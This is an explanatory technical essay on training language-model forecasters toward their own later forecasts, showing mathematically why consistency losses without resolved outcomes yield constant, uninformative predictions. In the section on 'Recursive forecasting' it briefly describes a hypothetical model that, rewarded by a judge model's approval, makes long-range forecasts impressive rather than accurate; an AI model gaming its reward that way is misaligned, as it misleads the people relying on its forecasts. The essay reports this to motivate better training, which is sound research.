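# Uninformative forecasts in models trained to agree with their own later predictions, and the real outcomes needed to prevent them

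## Training a forecast on the model's own later forecast

A forecasting model reads a question about a future event, along with any evidence it can find, and gives a probability that the event will happen. Today such a model is usually a large language model, often with access to news search. The ordinary way to train it is to wait until the outcome is known, compare the probability with the outcome, and adjust the model to do better on similar questions. The wait is a day for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at weeks or months for many policy decisions and economic indicators.

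Suppose developers ask a model on 7 August whether the challenger will win the presidential election of 7 November, and ask again on 7 September and 7 October. The model answers 50%, then 60%, then 70%, and the challenger wins. The three answers, followed by the result, make up a forecast chain. The result is called the resolved outcome, and an answer's horizon is the time between that answer and the result. The August answer has a horizon of three months, and the October answer has a horizon of one month.

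Suppose that in August a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning a November election, and in September it gives 60%. The September forecast is probably better because the model has read another month of polls, so developers can train the August forecast toward it two months before the vote. The 60% then serves as a self-generated target, a label that comes from the model itself. However, this training does not check either forecast against the election result. A model that answered 50% to every question in every month would match its own later answers perfectly and would be useless. The obvious remedy is outcome anchoring, which means keeping resolved outcomes among the training targets, but it is much less obvious how many of these outcomes a chain of forecasts needs.

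Besides arriving late, outcomes are noisy and sparse as training labels, according to the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A candidate with a true 60% chance of winning loses two times in five, and each loss pulls the model's forecast toward 0%. US presidential elections happen only every four years, so there are few comparable cases to average out the noise. Many other questions have no outcome yet or will never have a clear one. One of the paper's examples is whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education.

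They argue that the September forecast is a useful label for the August forecast because it contains whatever the model has learned in between, while the August forecast would add nothing as its own label. They support this with a small simulation comparing three estimates of an event's underlying probability at the question date: the market price on that date, a market price partway to resolution, and the outcome. Going from the early price to the intermediate price to the outcome, the estimates vary more but are less biased. With a moderate number of similar questions, the intermediate price can be more accurate than either of the others.

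The simulation concerns market prices, though, so it applies to a model's own forecasts only by analogy. Market prices come from people outside the model, whereas a model's September forecast comes from much the same weights as its August forecast and presumably shares most of its mistakes. Lee and colleagues do warn that an inaccurate model makes a noisy target.

### The temporal-difference update

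The idea is much older than language models. Sutton (1988) first treated it formally in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. In his example, a weatherman predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method adjusts Monday's prediction only once Saturday's weather is known. A temporal-difference method raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's prediction is made. Sutton also considers elections suited to this method, because each new poll slightly changes the likely result.

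In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the update now usually takes this form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun applies the formula to an election forecast like the one above.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the election |
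|---|---|---|
| s | the present state | the situation on 7 August |
| s′ | the next state | the situation on 7 September |
| V(s) | estimated value of the present state | the August forecast, 0.50 |
| V(s′) | estimated value of the next state | the September forecast, 0.60 |
| r | reward received on the way from s to s′ | 0, because nothing resolves before November |
| γ | discount on later rewards | 1, because a distant result counts in full |
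| α | learning rate, the size of the step | a small number, say 0.1 |

With these values the August forecast moves from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51.

A language model has no table of values to overwrite, so the update has to change its weights. Sutton's simplest rule for that case is Δw = α(P′ − P)∇P, where P is the earlier forecast, P′ is the later one, and ∇P is the direction in weight space that raises P fastest. This is the ordinary supervised rule with the later forecast in place of the outcome. The rule uses only the earlier forecast's gradient and treats the later forecast as a fixed number, which programmers call a stop-gradient. The update therefore aims only to move August's forecast toward September's, though September's may shift as a side effect because both come from the same weights. The penalty that this step reduces, typically the squared difference between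 the two forecasts, is called a consistency loss.

On 7 November the chain runs out of forecasts. The target for October's 70% is the result itself, 1 for a win; in the notation of the table, r is 1 and there is no further state to value. Sutton shows that the whole error of an early forecast is the sum of the revisions that follow it, which for August gives

1 − 0.50 = (0.60 − 0.50) + (0.70 − 0.60) + (1 − 0.70).

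Only the last bracket contains an actual outcome. Without it, the sum measures how much the forecasts changed, and a model can reduce that to zero by never changing them. Sutton's convergence proofs do not cover this case because they assume that every sequence ends in an actual outcome.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun wants such a chain for a different reason, to fix the model's incentives. The post opens with an imaginary model whose one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters and whose three-month forecasts are polished but wrong. During training, its developers could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month. They rewarded longer ones if a second model judged them good at the time they were made. If the forecasting model optimizes only for rewards that arrive soon, it will optimize for accuracy at short range and for impressiveness at long range. Arun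 proposes splitting the long forecast into short ones, so that the developers can check each one soon after the model makes it.

On 7 August, the trainers ask the model to predict the answer it will give on 7 September, when they will ask it to predict its 7 October forecast of the election. On 7 September, they ask that question and reward the August answer according to how close it came to the September answer. On 7 October, they ask who will win the election and reward the September answer according to how close it came to the October answer. On 7 November, they reward the October answer according to the election result.

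The argument that this produces unbiased forecasts of the election works backwards from November. In October, the model gets the highest reward on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. In September, it gets the highest reward by matching its October answer, so if it will report its actual belief in October, its best policy is to predict that report. The model could gain reward in September by foreseeing a mistake in October, but making that mistake would reduce its October reward, so it has an incentive to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to August.

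In a footnote, Arun adds the assumption that the later model can detect the mistake as well as the earlier one can. If the September model predicts an error that the October model will make anyway, training rewards the September model for giving the same wrong number. Some biases of this kind compound along the chain.

The developers explain the whole arrangement to the model, and Arun hopes that a capable forecaster would respond to the incentive before being trained on its errors. This works only if the model believes that the developers will reward it as described. If the developers do train the model on its errors, the scheme is close to ordinary temporal-difference learning. Arun reports no experiment with either version.

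Arun calls the final comparison with reality essential because without it, the model could "make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with future predictions". In the backwards argument, October's answer is the only one whose honesty does not depend on a later answer. If the developers drop the November reward, the October answer can be any probability, and the August and September answers earn full reward by repeating it.

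Developers can also train a model without self-generated targets. Ye and colleagues use questions that have already closed. Their model searches the news as it stood on several dates before resolution, and they score every dated forecast against the eventual outcome, so the August, September and October forecasts would all have the same target, 1. Training therefore can't reward a forecast merely for agreeing with the next one. But this method only works for questions with known answers, and self-generated targets are attractive because they avoid that restriction.

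### The martingale condition

A rational forecaster cannot know in advance which way the next revision will go. If the model's September forecast will be 60% whatever the polls show, its August forecast should already be 60%. The martingale condition states this formally: today's forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two fair coins. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. After the first toss it is either 50% or 0%, with equal probability, so the average is still 25%. Similarly, if the September forecast is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, the August forecast should be 50%.

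The condition also explains why Arun's nested questions have the same answer as the plain question about the election. If a forecaster satisfies it, their August forecast equals the average of their possible October forecasts, weighted by how likely each seems in August.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) defines the condition as an expected revision of zero whatever the starting probability, and reports widespread violations in language models, on forecasting questions among others. But the condition constrains only revisions, so a forecast that never changes satisfies it. Augenblick and Rabin note a related asymmetry in their statistical test, which tracks how much a forecaster's beliefs move. A single sequence of beliefs can be enough to reject rationality if it moves a great deal, but never because it moves very little.

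### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Distinguishing a useful forecaster from one that gives every question the same probability requires real outcomes and two separate measurements, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the questions to which it gives 30% should resolve "yes". Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to whether a question has resolved.

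The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so that lower is better, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the standard way to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

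To compute the terms, sort the N questions into groups that received the same forecast. Let P be the forecast in a group, n the number of questions in it, f the share of them that resolved "yes", and b the base rate, meaning the share of all N questions that did. Then:

- calibration error is the sum over groups of (n/N)(f − P)²
- discrimination is the sum over groups of (n/N)(f − b)²
- base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions and is the same for every forecaster

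If a model forecasts 30% for each of 100 questions, and 30 of them resolve "yes", there is one group, with P, f and b all equal to 0.30. Calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so the score is just the remaining term, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Averaging the squared errors directly, thirty of 0.7² and seventy of 0.3², also gives 0.21. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts give no information about any single event beyond the base rate.

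A model trained on self-generated targets can learn to give the same forecast for every question. That forecast may be a middling probability, such as 50% or the base rate (hedged collapse), or a near-certain answer (confident collapse). The table compares three constant forecasts with those of a forecaster with some discrimination, all on the same 100 questions.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
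|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question (hedged collapse) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% on every question (hedged collapse) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 99% on every question (confident collapse) | 0.476 | 0 | 0.686 |
| 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 resolve "yes"; 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

If the model repeats its constant forecast at every date, the consistency loss is zero in each of the first three rows. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes reveals the 99% model's calibration error. The 30% model passes any calibration check, so only its lack of discrimination shows that its forecasts are uninformative.

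A low Brier score is also weak evidence that a model's forecasts are informative. On questions with a base rate of 5%, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show that real models can score close to a constant forecast. They tested six language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools and no context. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models, all since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, statistically no better than the constant, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did worse at 0.234. The constant had the benefit of hindsight, because Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the same questions. These scores don't show that the Qwen models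 had collapsed, since a model can also get such a score with varied but badly calibrated forecasts.

Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. If events that a model puts at 99% happen 30% of the time, its users can read each 99% as 30%. But if the model gives a hundred events the same 99%, this correction won't help users tell which thirty will happen.

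## Theory: why constant forecasts satisfy a consistency loss

Any constant forecast, whether 30% or 99%, has a consistency loss of zero. A squared difference cannot be lower than zero, so further training on this loss will not correct the forecast.

Whether training pushes a model toward a constant depends on which forecasts an update can change. If gradients flow into both forecasts, an update moves September's forecast toward August's as well as August's toward September's. This penalises every revision, including those the evidence justifies. If a stop-gradient fixes September's forecast during the update, training enforces only the martingale condition, which a good forecaster can satisfy while revising a great deal. The two versions are easy to confuse because their code can differ by one function call and they give the same loss for the same forecasts.

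### A worked example

Suppose today's evidence about an event is evenly balanced. Tomorrow's news will lead with equal chance to state a, where the event has a probability of 0.9, or to state b, where it has a probability of 0.1. The model forecasts p₀ today and p₁ tomorrow. Tomorrow's forecast can differ between the states, with values p(a) and p(b). The correct forecasts are 0.5 today, then 0.9 in state a or 0.1 in state b.

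The developers minimise

w·E[(p₁ − Y)²] + E[(p₀ − p₁)²]

where Y is the resolved outcome, 1 or 0, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The left-hand term is outcome anchoring, with a weight of w, and the right-hand term is the consistency loss.

The correct forecasts have a consistency loss of 0.16, because the forecast moves by 0.4 whichever state arrives. A constant forecast of 50% has a consistency loss of zero. The correct forecasts have a lower Brier score on the outcome term, 0.09 against 0.25. If the outcome term has weight w, the total loss is 0.09w + 0.16 for the correct forecasts and 0.25w for the constant forecast. The two totals are equal at w = 1, and the uninformative constant forecast has the lower total at any smaller w.

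If gradients flow into both forecasts, the minimum lies between these two candidates. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

w(p(a) − 0.9) + (p(a) − p₀) = 0

and since p₀ is 0.5 by symmetry,

p(a) = (0.9w + 0.5)/(w + 1).

With a stop-gradient, the consistency loss has no effect on p(a). Only the outcome term determines it, and that term is lowest at p(a) = 0.9 for any weight w above zero. A small w slows learning, but the forecast still reaches 0.9.

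| Weight on outcomes, w | Forecasts in a and b, gradients into both | Brier score of those forecasts | Forecasts in a and b, stop-gradient | Brier score of those forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.091 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.130 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.222 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.247 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 |
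| 0 | any constant | 0.25 or more | wherever they started | depends on the start |

In the middle rows, only calibration suffers. Forecasts of 0.54 and 0.46 separate the two states as well as 0.9 and 0.1 do, and anyone with enough resolved outcomes could recalibrate them to 0.9 and 0.1. But at w = 0.01, a model that answers in whole percentages gives 50% in both states, so recalibration cannot recover the separation.

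### Gradients into both forecasts

The reason for the shrinkage is that the squared consistency loss has two parts:

E[(p₀ − p₁)²] = (p₀ − E[p₁])² + Var(p₁)

The squared bracket on the right measures how far the forecasts violate the martingale condition, and the variance measures how widely tomorrow's forecasts spread. For the correct forecasts in the example, the bracket is zero and the whole loss of 0.16 is variance.

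Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive the general version and compare it with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the squared error also includes a term for noise in the labels, but this term is harmless because the model cannot change the labels. With a consistency loss, the labels are the model's own later forecasts, so the model can make them less noisy by responding less to new information. The loss reaches zero only when the model doesn't respond to new information at all.

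The effect gets worse as the chain gets longer. Suppose news of state a arrives, raising the correct forecast to 90%, and the model then makes twelve more forecasts before the event resolves, with no further news and with w = 1. Because the loss penalizes squared differences, many small moves add up to a smaller penalty than a single large one. The loss is lowest when the jump is split into thirteen equal steps of about three points. The forecasts rise from 53% to 56%, 59% and eventually 87%, and the remaining gap to 90% is left as error. In general, with n forecasts still to come, the first one moves by only w/(1 + nw) of the justified amount.

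In state a, every forecast is higher than the one before, so anyone who knew this model could predict its revisions. Training successive forecasts to agree has thus produced forecasts that violate the martingale condition. In study notes on Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, chizkidd (2026) calls the same method "naive" because it achieves something like temporal smoothing instead of accurate prediction.

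As Jiang and Xie recount, Baird proposed in 1995 to remove the variance term by drawing two independent next states from the same starting point. For a forecaster, that would mean two independent Septembers following the same August, with forecasts p₁ and p₁′. The average of (p₀ − p₁)(p₀ − p₁′) is exactly the squared bracket, without the variance. A simulator can generate the second September, but the historical record contains only one. A later method trains a second model to predict p₁, uses that model's errors to estimate the variance, and subtracts the estimate. This works only if the second model can represent the average it has to predict. Even if the variance is removed perfectly, the loss measures only the martingale condition, so constant forecasts still score zero.

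*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) applies a squared loss of this type to step-by-step reasoning in language models, without any such correction. There, the next state is the text so far plus the token the model just wrote. Nothing random happens between states, so the variance term vanishes. Forecasting is different because the model does not determine what happens between August and September.

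### Stop-gradient on the later forecast

With a stop-gradient, the average update to today's forecast is proportional to E[p₁] − p₀. This difference is zero whenever the forecasts meet the martingale condition, so every such set of forecasts is a fixed point, meaning that training does not change it on average.

Without outcomes, the example has many fixed points. Tomorrow's forecasts have no target, so they stay where they started, and today's forecast moves to their average. If the model starts with 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps them and learns the correct 0.5 for today. If it starts with 0.7 and 0.6, it learns 0.65. If it starts with the correct forecasts reversed, 0.1 in state a and 0.9 in state b, it also learns 0.5 for today. These reversed forecasts satisfy the martingale condition as well as the correct ones do and carry as much information, but with the wrong sign, and their Brier score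 of 0.73 is far worse than that of a constant 50%. Constant forecasts are the special case in which p(a) and p(b) are equal, and training reaches them only if p(a) and p(b) start out equal.

This conclusion relies on the model being able to change one forecast without disturbing another, and a neural network cannot do that, because its forecasts share weights. (Image networks share their weights as well, and there a stop-gradient often does prevent collapse.)

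An example in chizkidd's notes shows how sharing a weight between estimates can make them diverge. Two successive states have estimated values of θ and 2θ, where θ is the shared weight. Moving the earlier estimate up toward the later one increases θ, which raises the later estimate by twice as much. If later values are discounted lightly enough and training uses only this transition, both estimates grow without limit.

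Probabilities can't grow without limit, but the same arrangement can cause confident collapse, in which forecasts approach 0% or 100%, even with the stop-gradient in place. Let θ and 2θ be the log-odds of the August and September forecasts. At θ = 0.4, the forecasts are 60% and 69%. Training the August forecast toward the September forecast raises θ, and by θ = 1 they are 73% and 88%. The September forecast is still higher, so training keeps raising θ and both forecasts approach 100%. If θ starts negative, they approach 0%.

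Real outcomes do not always prevent such instability. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which training toward a fixed target diverges even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer exactly. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto attribute this kind of failure to a combination of three things: estimates that share weights, targets that are themselves estimates, and training data that over-represents some transitions. Training mostly on the early links of unresolved chains combines all three.

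### Which constant the model reaches

Squared error is zero at every constant forecast, so the loss alone does not determine which constant the model reaches. If gradients flow into both forecasts and there are no outcomes, the starting forecasts determine it. When the model can adjust each forecast separately and with the same step size, every update moves the two forecasts being compared by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves their sum unchanged. In the two-state example, starting forecasts of 60% today, 95% in state a and 55% in state b all end at their average, 70%.

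Even a very small weight on outcomes determines which constant the forecasts approach. In the worked example, all the forecasts approach 50%, the base rate, as w approaches zero. In general, the base rate is the constant with the lowest Brier score, so a consistency loss with a very small weight on outcomes produces hedged collapse at the base rate.

Language-model developers more often use losses based on logarithms. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, behaves like squared error here. It is zero when the two forecasts are equal, whatever their value. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is different:

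cross-entropy = −p₁ ln p₀ − (1 − p₁) ln(1 − p₀) = KL divergence + entropy of p₁

The entropy of p₁ measures how uncertain the later forecast is. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a model that always gives the same forecast, the KL divergence is zero and only the entropy is left.

| Constant forecast | Squared error | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
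| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy therefore favours confident collapse if gradients flow into the target. When the earlier forecast is above 50%, raising the later one always reduces the loss, whatever the evidence. In the two-state example, the correct forecasts have a loss of 0.693, the same as a constant 50%, while a constant forecast of 0% or 100% has a loss of zero.

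Adding a few real outcomes does not fix this. Suppose the base rate is 30% and the developers add cross-entropy against real outcomes to the consistency loss, with a weight of 0.1. The constant forecast with the lowest total loss is then about 0.6%, far below the base rate.

A stop-gradient on p₁ removes the problem. The entropy of p₁ does not depend on the earlier forecast, so cross-entropy and KL divergence then have the same gradient. A developer who leaves out the stop-gradient thus gets a different kind of collapse with cross-entropy than with squared error.

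### Outcomes make the solution unique

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, work out what outcomes add. They study classifiers that revise a prediction as they read more of a text, which has the same structure as a forecast chain. They train the last prediction on the true label and each earlier prediction on the one after it, with a stop-gradient. (This also made real text classifiers more accurate.) Correct predictions satisfy the equation

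P = QP + R

P is a table of forecasts, with a row for each unresolved state and a column for each outcome. Q contains the probabilities of moving from one unresolved state to another by the next date. R contains the probabilities of resolving by the next date, again with a column for each outcome. A forecast is therefore an average of the forecasts that may come next and the outcomes that may come next. For the chance that the event happens in the two-state example, the equation amounts to three lines:

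- p₀ = 0.5·p(a) + 0.5·p(b)
- p(a) = 0.9
- p(b) = 0.1

The coefficients in the top line come from Q, and the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 come from R.

Under their Proposition 1, repeatedly replacing P with QP + R leads to the correct forecasts from any starting guess, provided every state can eventually reach an outcome. Suppose the initial guess is 30% everywhere. After one pass, the forecasts are 30% today, 90% in state a and 10% in state b. After a second pass, today's forecast is 50%, and all three are correct. The forecasts don't stay constant because R brings real outcomes into the forecasts for the last states before an outcome, and Q passes that information back to earlier states.

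The equation has only one solution if every state can reach an outcome. Suppose P and P′ both satisfy it. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels R and leaves P − P′ = Q(P − P′), and applying this n times gives P − P′ = Qⁿ(P − P′). The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of moving between unresolved states in n steps. Because every state can reach an outcome, these probabilities shrink to zero as n grows, so P − P′ must be zero.

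Proposition 2 shows that if the model stores a separate forecast for each state, repeatedly minimising their loss on data is the same as repeating the update above, with Q and R replaced by the frequencies in the data. Suppose ten questions pass through some state. By the next date, four have resolved "yes", one has resolved "no", and five are in another state where the current forecast is 60%. The new forecast for the original state is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. With enough data, the frequencies approach the true probabilities, and so do the forecasts. Maystre and colleagues caution that the theory does not strictly apply to large language models, which share weights across very many states.

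Without resolved outcomes, developers lose every line of the equation that contains numbers from R. In the two-state example, only the top line is left. It ties today's forecast to tomorrow's, but p(a) and p(b) can take any values, as in the stop-gradient training described above.

Losing R does more damage if states can recur. Suppose a model distinguishes only whether the challenger leads or trails in the polls, and ignores the date. Each month there is a 20% chance that the situation switches. If the model starts with forecasts of 70% when the challenger leads and 30% when the challenger trails, they become 62% and 38% after one pass, then 57% and 43%, and eventually 50% in both situations. If it starts with 90% and 50%, both forecasts eventually reach 70%.

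Training can only end in a constant here, because the higher of the two forecasts must equal an average of itself and the lower one, which is impossible unless they are the same. So training with a stop-gradient can end in non-constant forecasts only if the chain never revisits a state. A model that sees the date meets this condition, at least formally, because dates never repeat. But to generalise, a model must treat similar situations on different dates alike, which brings it closer to the polling example.

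### When the data leave out transitions

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies the same gap in reinforcement learning, where the Bellman equation has the same role as the equation above. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state must equal the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides, and the value error is the estimated value's distance from the true value. The paper shows that a low Bellman error is weak evidence of a low value error.

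Their simplest case has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The dataset contains the transition from s₀ to s₁ but not what follows s₁. If γ = 0.99 and the model assigns values of 100 to s₀ and 100/0.99 (about 101) to s₁, the Bellman error on the dataset is 100 − 0.99 × (100/0.99) = 0, but the value error at s₀ is 100. Any other nonzero number could replace 100, so infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the equation exactly. They prove that this can happen whenever the data lack a transition that affects the value of a state in the dataset.

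Forecasts are not discounted, so γ is 1 and the two values in the example become equal. The wrong solution is then a constant forecast. A model that gives an impossible event a 70% chance in both August and September has no Bellman error on the link between the two forecasts. A set of unresolved questions allows this wrong solution because every chain in it lacks its last transition.

Even with complete data, the Bellman error can be much smaller than the error in the estimates. If every estimate is too high by 1, most of the error cancels and the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. If each estimate is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. With γ = 1, a uniform bias cancels completely at every link except the last, so if a model's forecasts are all 20 points too high, the error appears only when a question resolves.

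Fujimoto and colleagues also compared training with gradients into both estimates and training toward a fixed target, on five simulated robots. The simulations were deterministic, so the variance term played no part. Some datasets came from the policy whose value the model had to estimate, and others came from noisier versions of it, which left more of the relevant transitions out. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

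| Training | Source of the data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients into both | the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Gradients into both | noisiest version | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fixed target | the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fixed target | noisiest version | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, training with gradients into both estimates gave a Bellman error thousands of times lower than fixed-target training did, but a value error six times higher. Fixed-target training had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots. The paper attributes the difference to whether training can change the target. If it can, the model can make the two estimates agree by altering the one it has no data for.

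This is good evidence for using a stop-gradient, but not for training without real outcomes. The simulated robots receive real rewards throughout each run, so even the noisiest dataset contains many facts about the quantity the model has to predict, whereas a chain of unresolved forecasts contains none.

Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue that Bellman errors can identify the best of several trained models. Their method estimates the error with a separate regression, which reduces the bias from the variance term, and it selects well on tasks that include Atari games. However, their guarantee requires every combination of state and action to appear in the data with some minimum frequency ψ. The bound on the value error is proportional to 1/(√ψ(1 − γ)), so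 it is infinite if any combination is missing or if γ is 1. In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) defend minimising the Bellman error on the ground that it converges more reliably than the usual alternatives when estimates share weights. They cite Fujimoto and colleagues' result without disputing it.

Without a discount, the Bellman equation can have many solutions even with complete data. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives an example with two states, where an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or switch for a reward of −1. The best policy is to stay forever, so both true values are 0. But any two values that differ by no more than 1 satisfy the equation, including 40 and 40. The agent never has to reach an end state, just as a question with no closing date may never resolve.

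## Theory: how many outcomes are needed, and where in the chain

If every situation can lead to an outcome and there is unlimited data, only one set of forecasts fits that data, however small the share of training targets that are outcomes. With a limited number of resolved questions, the forecasts contain sampling error, which depends on how the chains connect. Most of the theory on this error concerns tables that store a separate forecast for each situation, so for a language model it gives order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

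### Chains that pass through the same situations

Developers can use a set of resolved questions in two ways. Direct estimation forecasts the share of questions passing through a given situation that resolved "yes". Temporal-difference estimation forecasts the average of the forecasts for the situations that came next, and uses outcomes only for the last situation before a question resolves. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compare the accuracy of both methods on the same complete chains of situations, each ending in an outcome. They assume that what happens next depends only on the present situation.

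Their example is an online shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click all reach the same checkout page, where a few buy. Each version is shown to 1,000 visitors, of whom on average 50 click and 2 buy. Direct estimation relies on about two sales per version. Temporal-difference estimation multiplies each version's click rate by the chance of buying at the checkout, which it estimates from all 5,000 visitors who got there, about 200 of whom bought. With these numbers, its squared error is about a twentieth of the direct method's.

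The general result uses what Cheikhi and Russo call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a situation s and a situation s′ that may follow it, let C(s, s′) be the share of visits to s′ that come from chains that have passed through s. For one version of the web page and the checkout, this share is 1/100. The coefficient C(s) is a weighted average of these shares. The weights are larger for situations that chains from s visit often, and for those where the next step can change the expected result a great deal. As the number of chains grows,

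(squared error of temporal-difference estimation) / (squared error of direct estimation) → C(s).

If 60% of the relevant later traffic has passed through s, self-generated targets cut the squared error by only 40%.

Maystre and colleagues adapt one of the paper's examples to predictions of a yes-or-no result. The chain has several dates, with W possible situations at each. It is equally likely to move to any of the W situations at the next date, and after the last date it resolves "yes" half the time. Each starting situation therefore accounts for 1/W of the chains that pass through any later situation. Their Proposition 3 states that the squared error for a forecast at the first date is W times smaller with temporal-difference estimation, which uses self-generated targets, than with direct estimation. If W is 10, a standard error of one percentage point takes about 25,000 outcomes with direct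 estimation and 2,500 with temporal-difference estimation. Cheikhi and Russo found a similar ratio in a simulation with less regular transitions, where self-generated targets made the squared error about five times smaller with five situations per date, 120 dates and 2,000 chains.

The example with equal probabilities is unusually favourable because a chain's starting point does not affect its result. The correct forecast is 50% everywhere, so a model in hedged collapse at 50% would be exactly right.

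The gain is often larger for the difference between two forecasts. If chains from two different August situations always pass through the same October situation, an error in the October forecast moves both August forecasts by the same amount and cancels in their difference. Cheikhi and Russo show that the squared error of such a difference is at most proportional to the crossing time, which is the average number of steps before one chain reaches a situation that the other has visited, when the chains are paired to meet as early as possible. In their simulation, temporal-difference estimates of a difference had up to 100 times less squared error than direct estimates.

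Discrimination depends on differences between forecasts, so self-generated targets might help a model rank events before it has enough outcomes to set the level of its probabilities. However, the simulated chains gave a random reward at every step, which made direct estimation very noisy for long chains. A forecast chain has a single result of 0 or 1, whose variance is at most 0.25 regardless of the chain's length, so self-generated targets have less noise to remove.

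The gain disappears if chains from different starting points meet only when they resolve, since C(s) is then 1 and both methods give the same estimate. It also disappears if the description of each situation includes too much history. If the shop records each checkout visit together with the page version that led to it, there are 100 separate checkout situations and nothing to pool. A language model that reads the full text of a question has the same problem, since hardly any two questions have the same text. It can pool outcomes only by treating different texts as similar.

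*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reports that neural networks trained directly on results can also pool experience in this way, by combining pieces of different trajectories. Temporal-difference methods did so slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference. The factor of W is therefore a poor guide to what a large language model would gain.

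A description can also leave out too much. If the page version affects whether visitors buy after they click, merging all checkout visits biases the estimate for every version. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies a related problem in a control task with a hidden variable. Learning from one-step targets went wrong, and the remedy was to include more observed costs in each target before relying on an estimate. Targets that reached 1.9 to 3.4 times as far ahead as the hidden variable's typical memory removed half of the excess cost. By analogy, if a campaign has a hidden weakness that takes three months to show in the polls, a forecast made one month later will be a poor target.

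Cheikhi and Russo's method fits all the data at once. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, study training that draws fresh data for each round of updates. In the long run, the variance of temporal-difference estimates is still no higher than that of direct ones. But the advantage disappears if every sample from a state leads to the same next state, because the target then averages many copies of one estimate. In their simulation of an eight-state loop, giving each step a 25% chance of staying put reduced the error, because it spread the targets over more states, whose errors were partly independent.

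### Rare events

Direct estimation is especially wasteful for rare events. Suppose a bank fails only after passing through three stages, each with a 10% chance of leading to the next, so one bank in 1,000 fails. Estimating that chance with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 complete histories. If developers can instead observe banks at each stage, they can estimate the three 10% chances separately and multiply them. About 2,700 observations per stage, or 8,100 in all, give the same accuracy.

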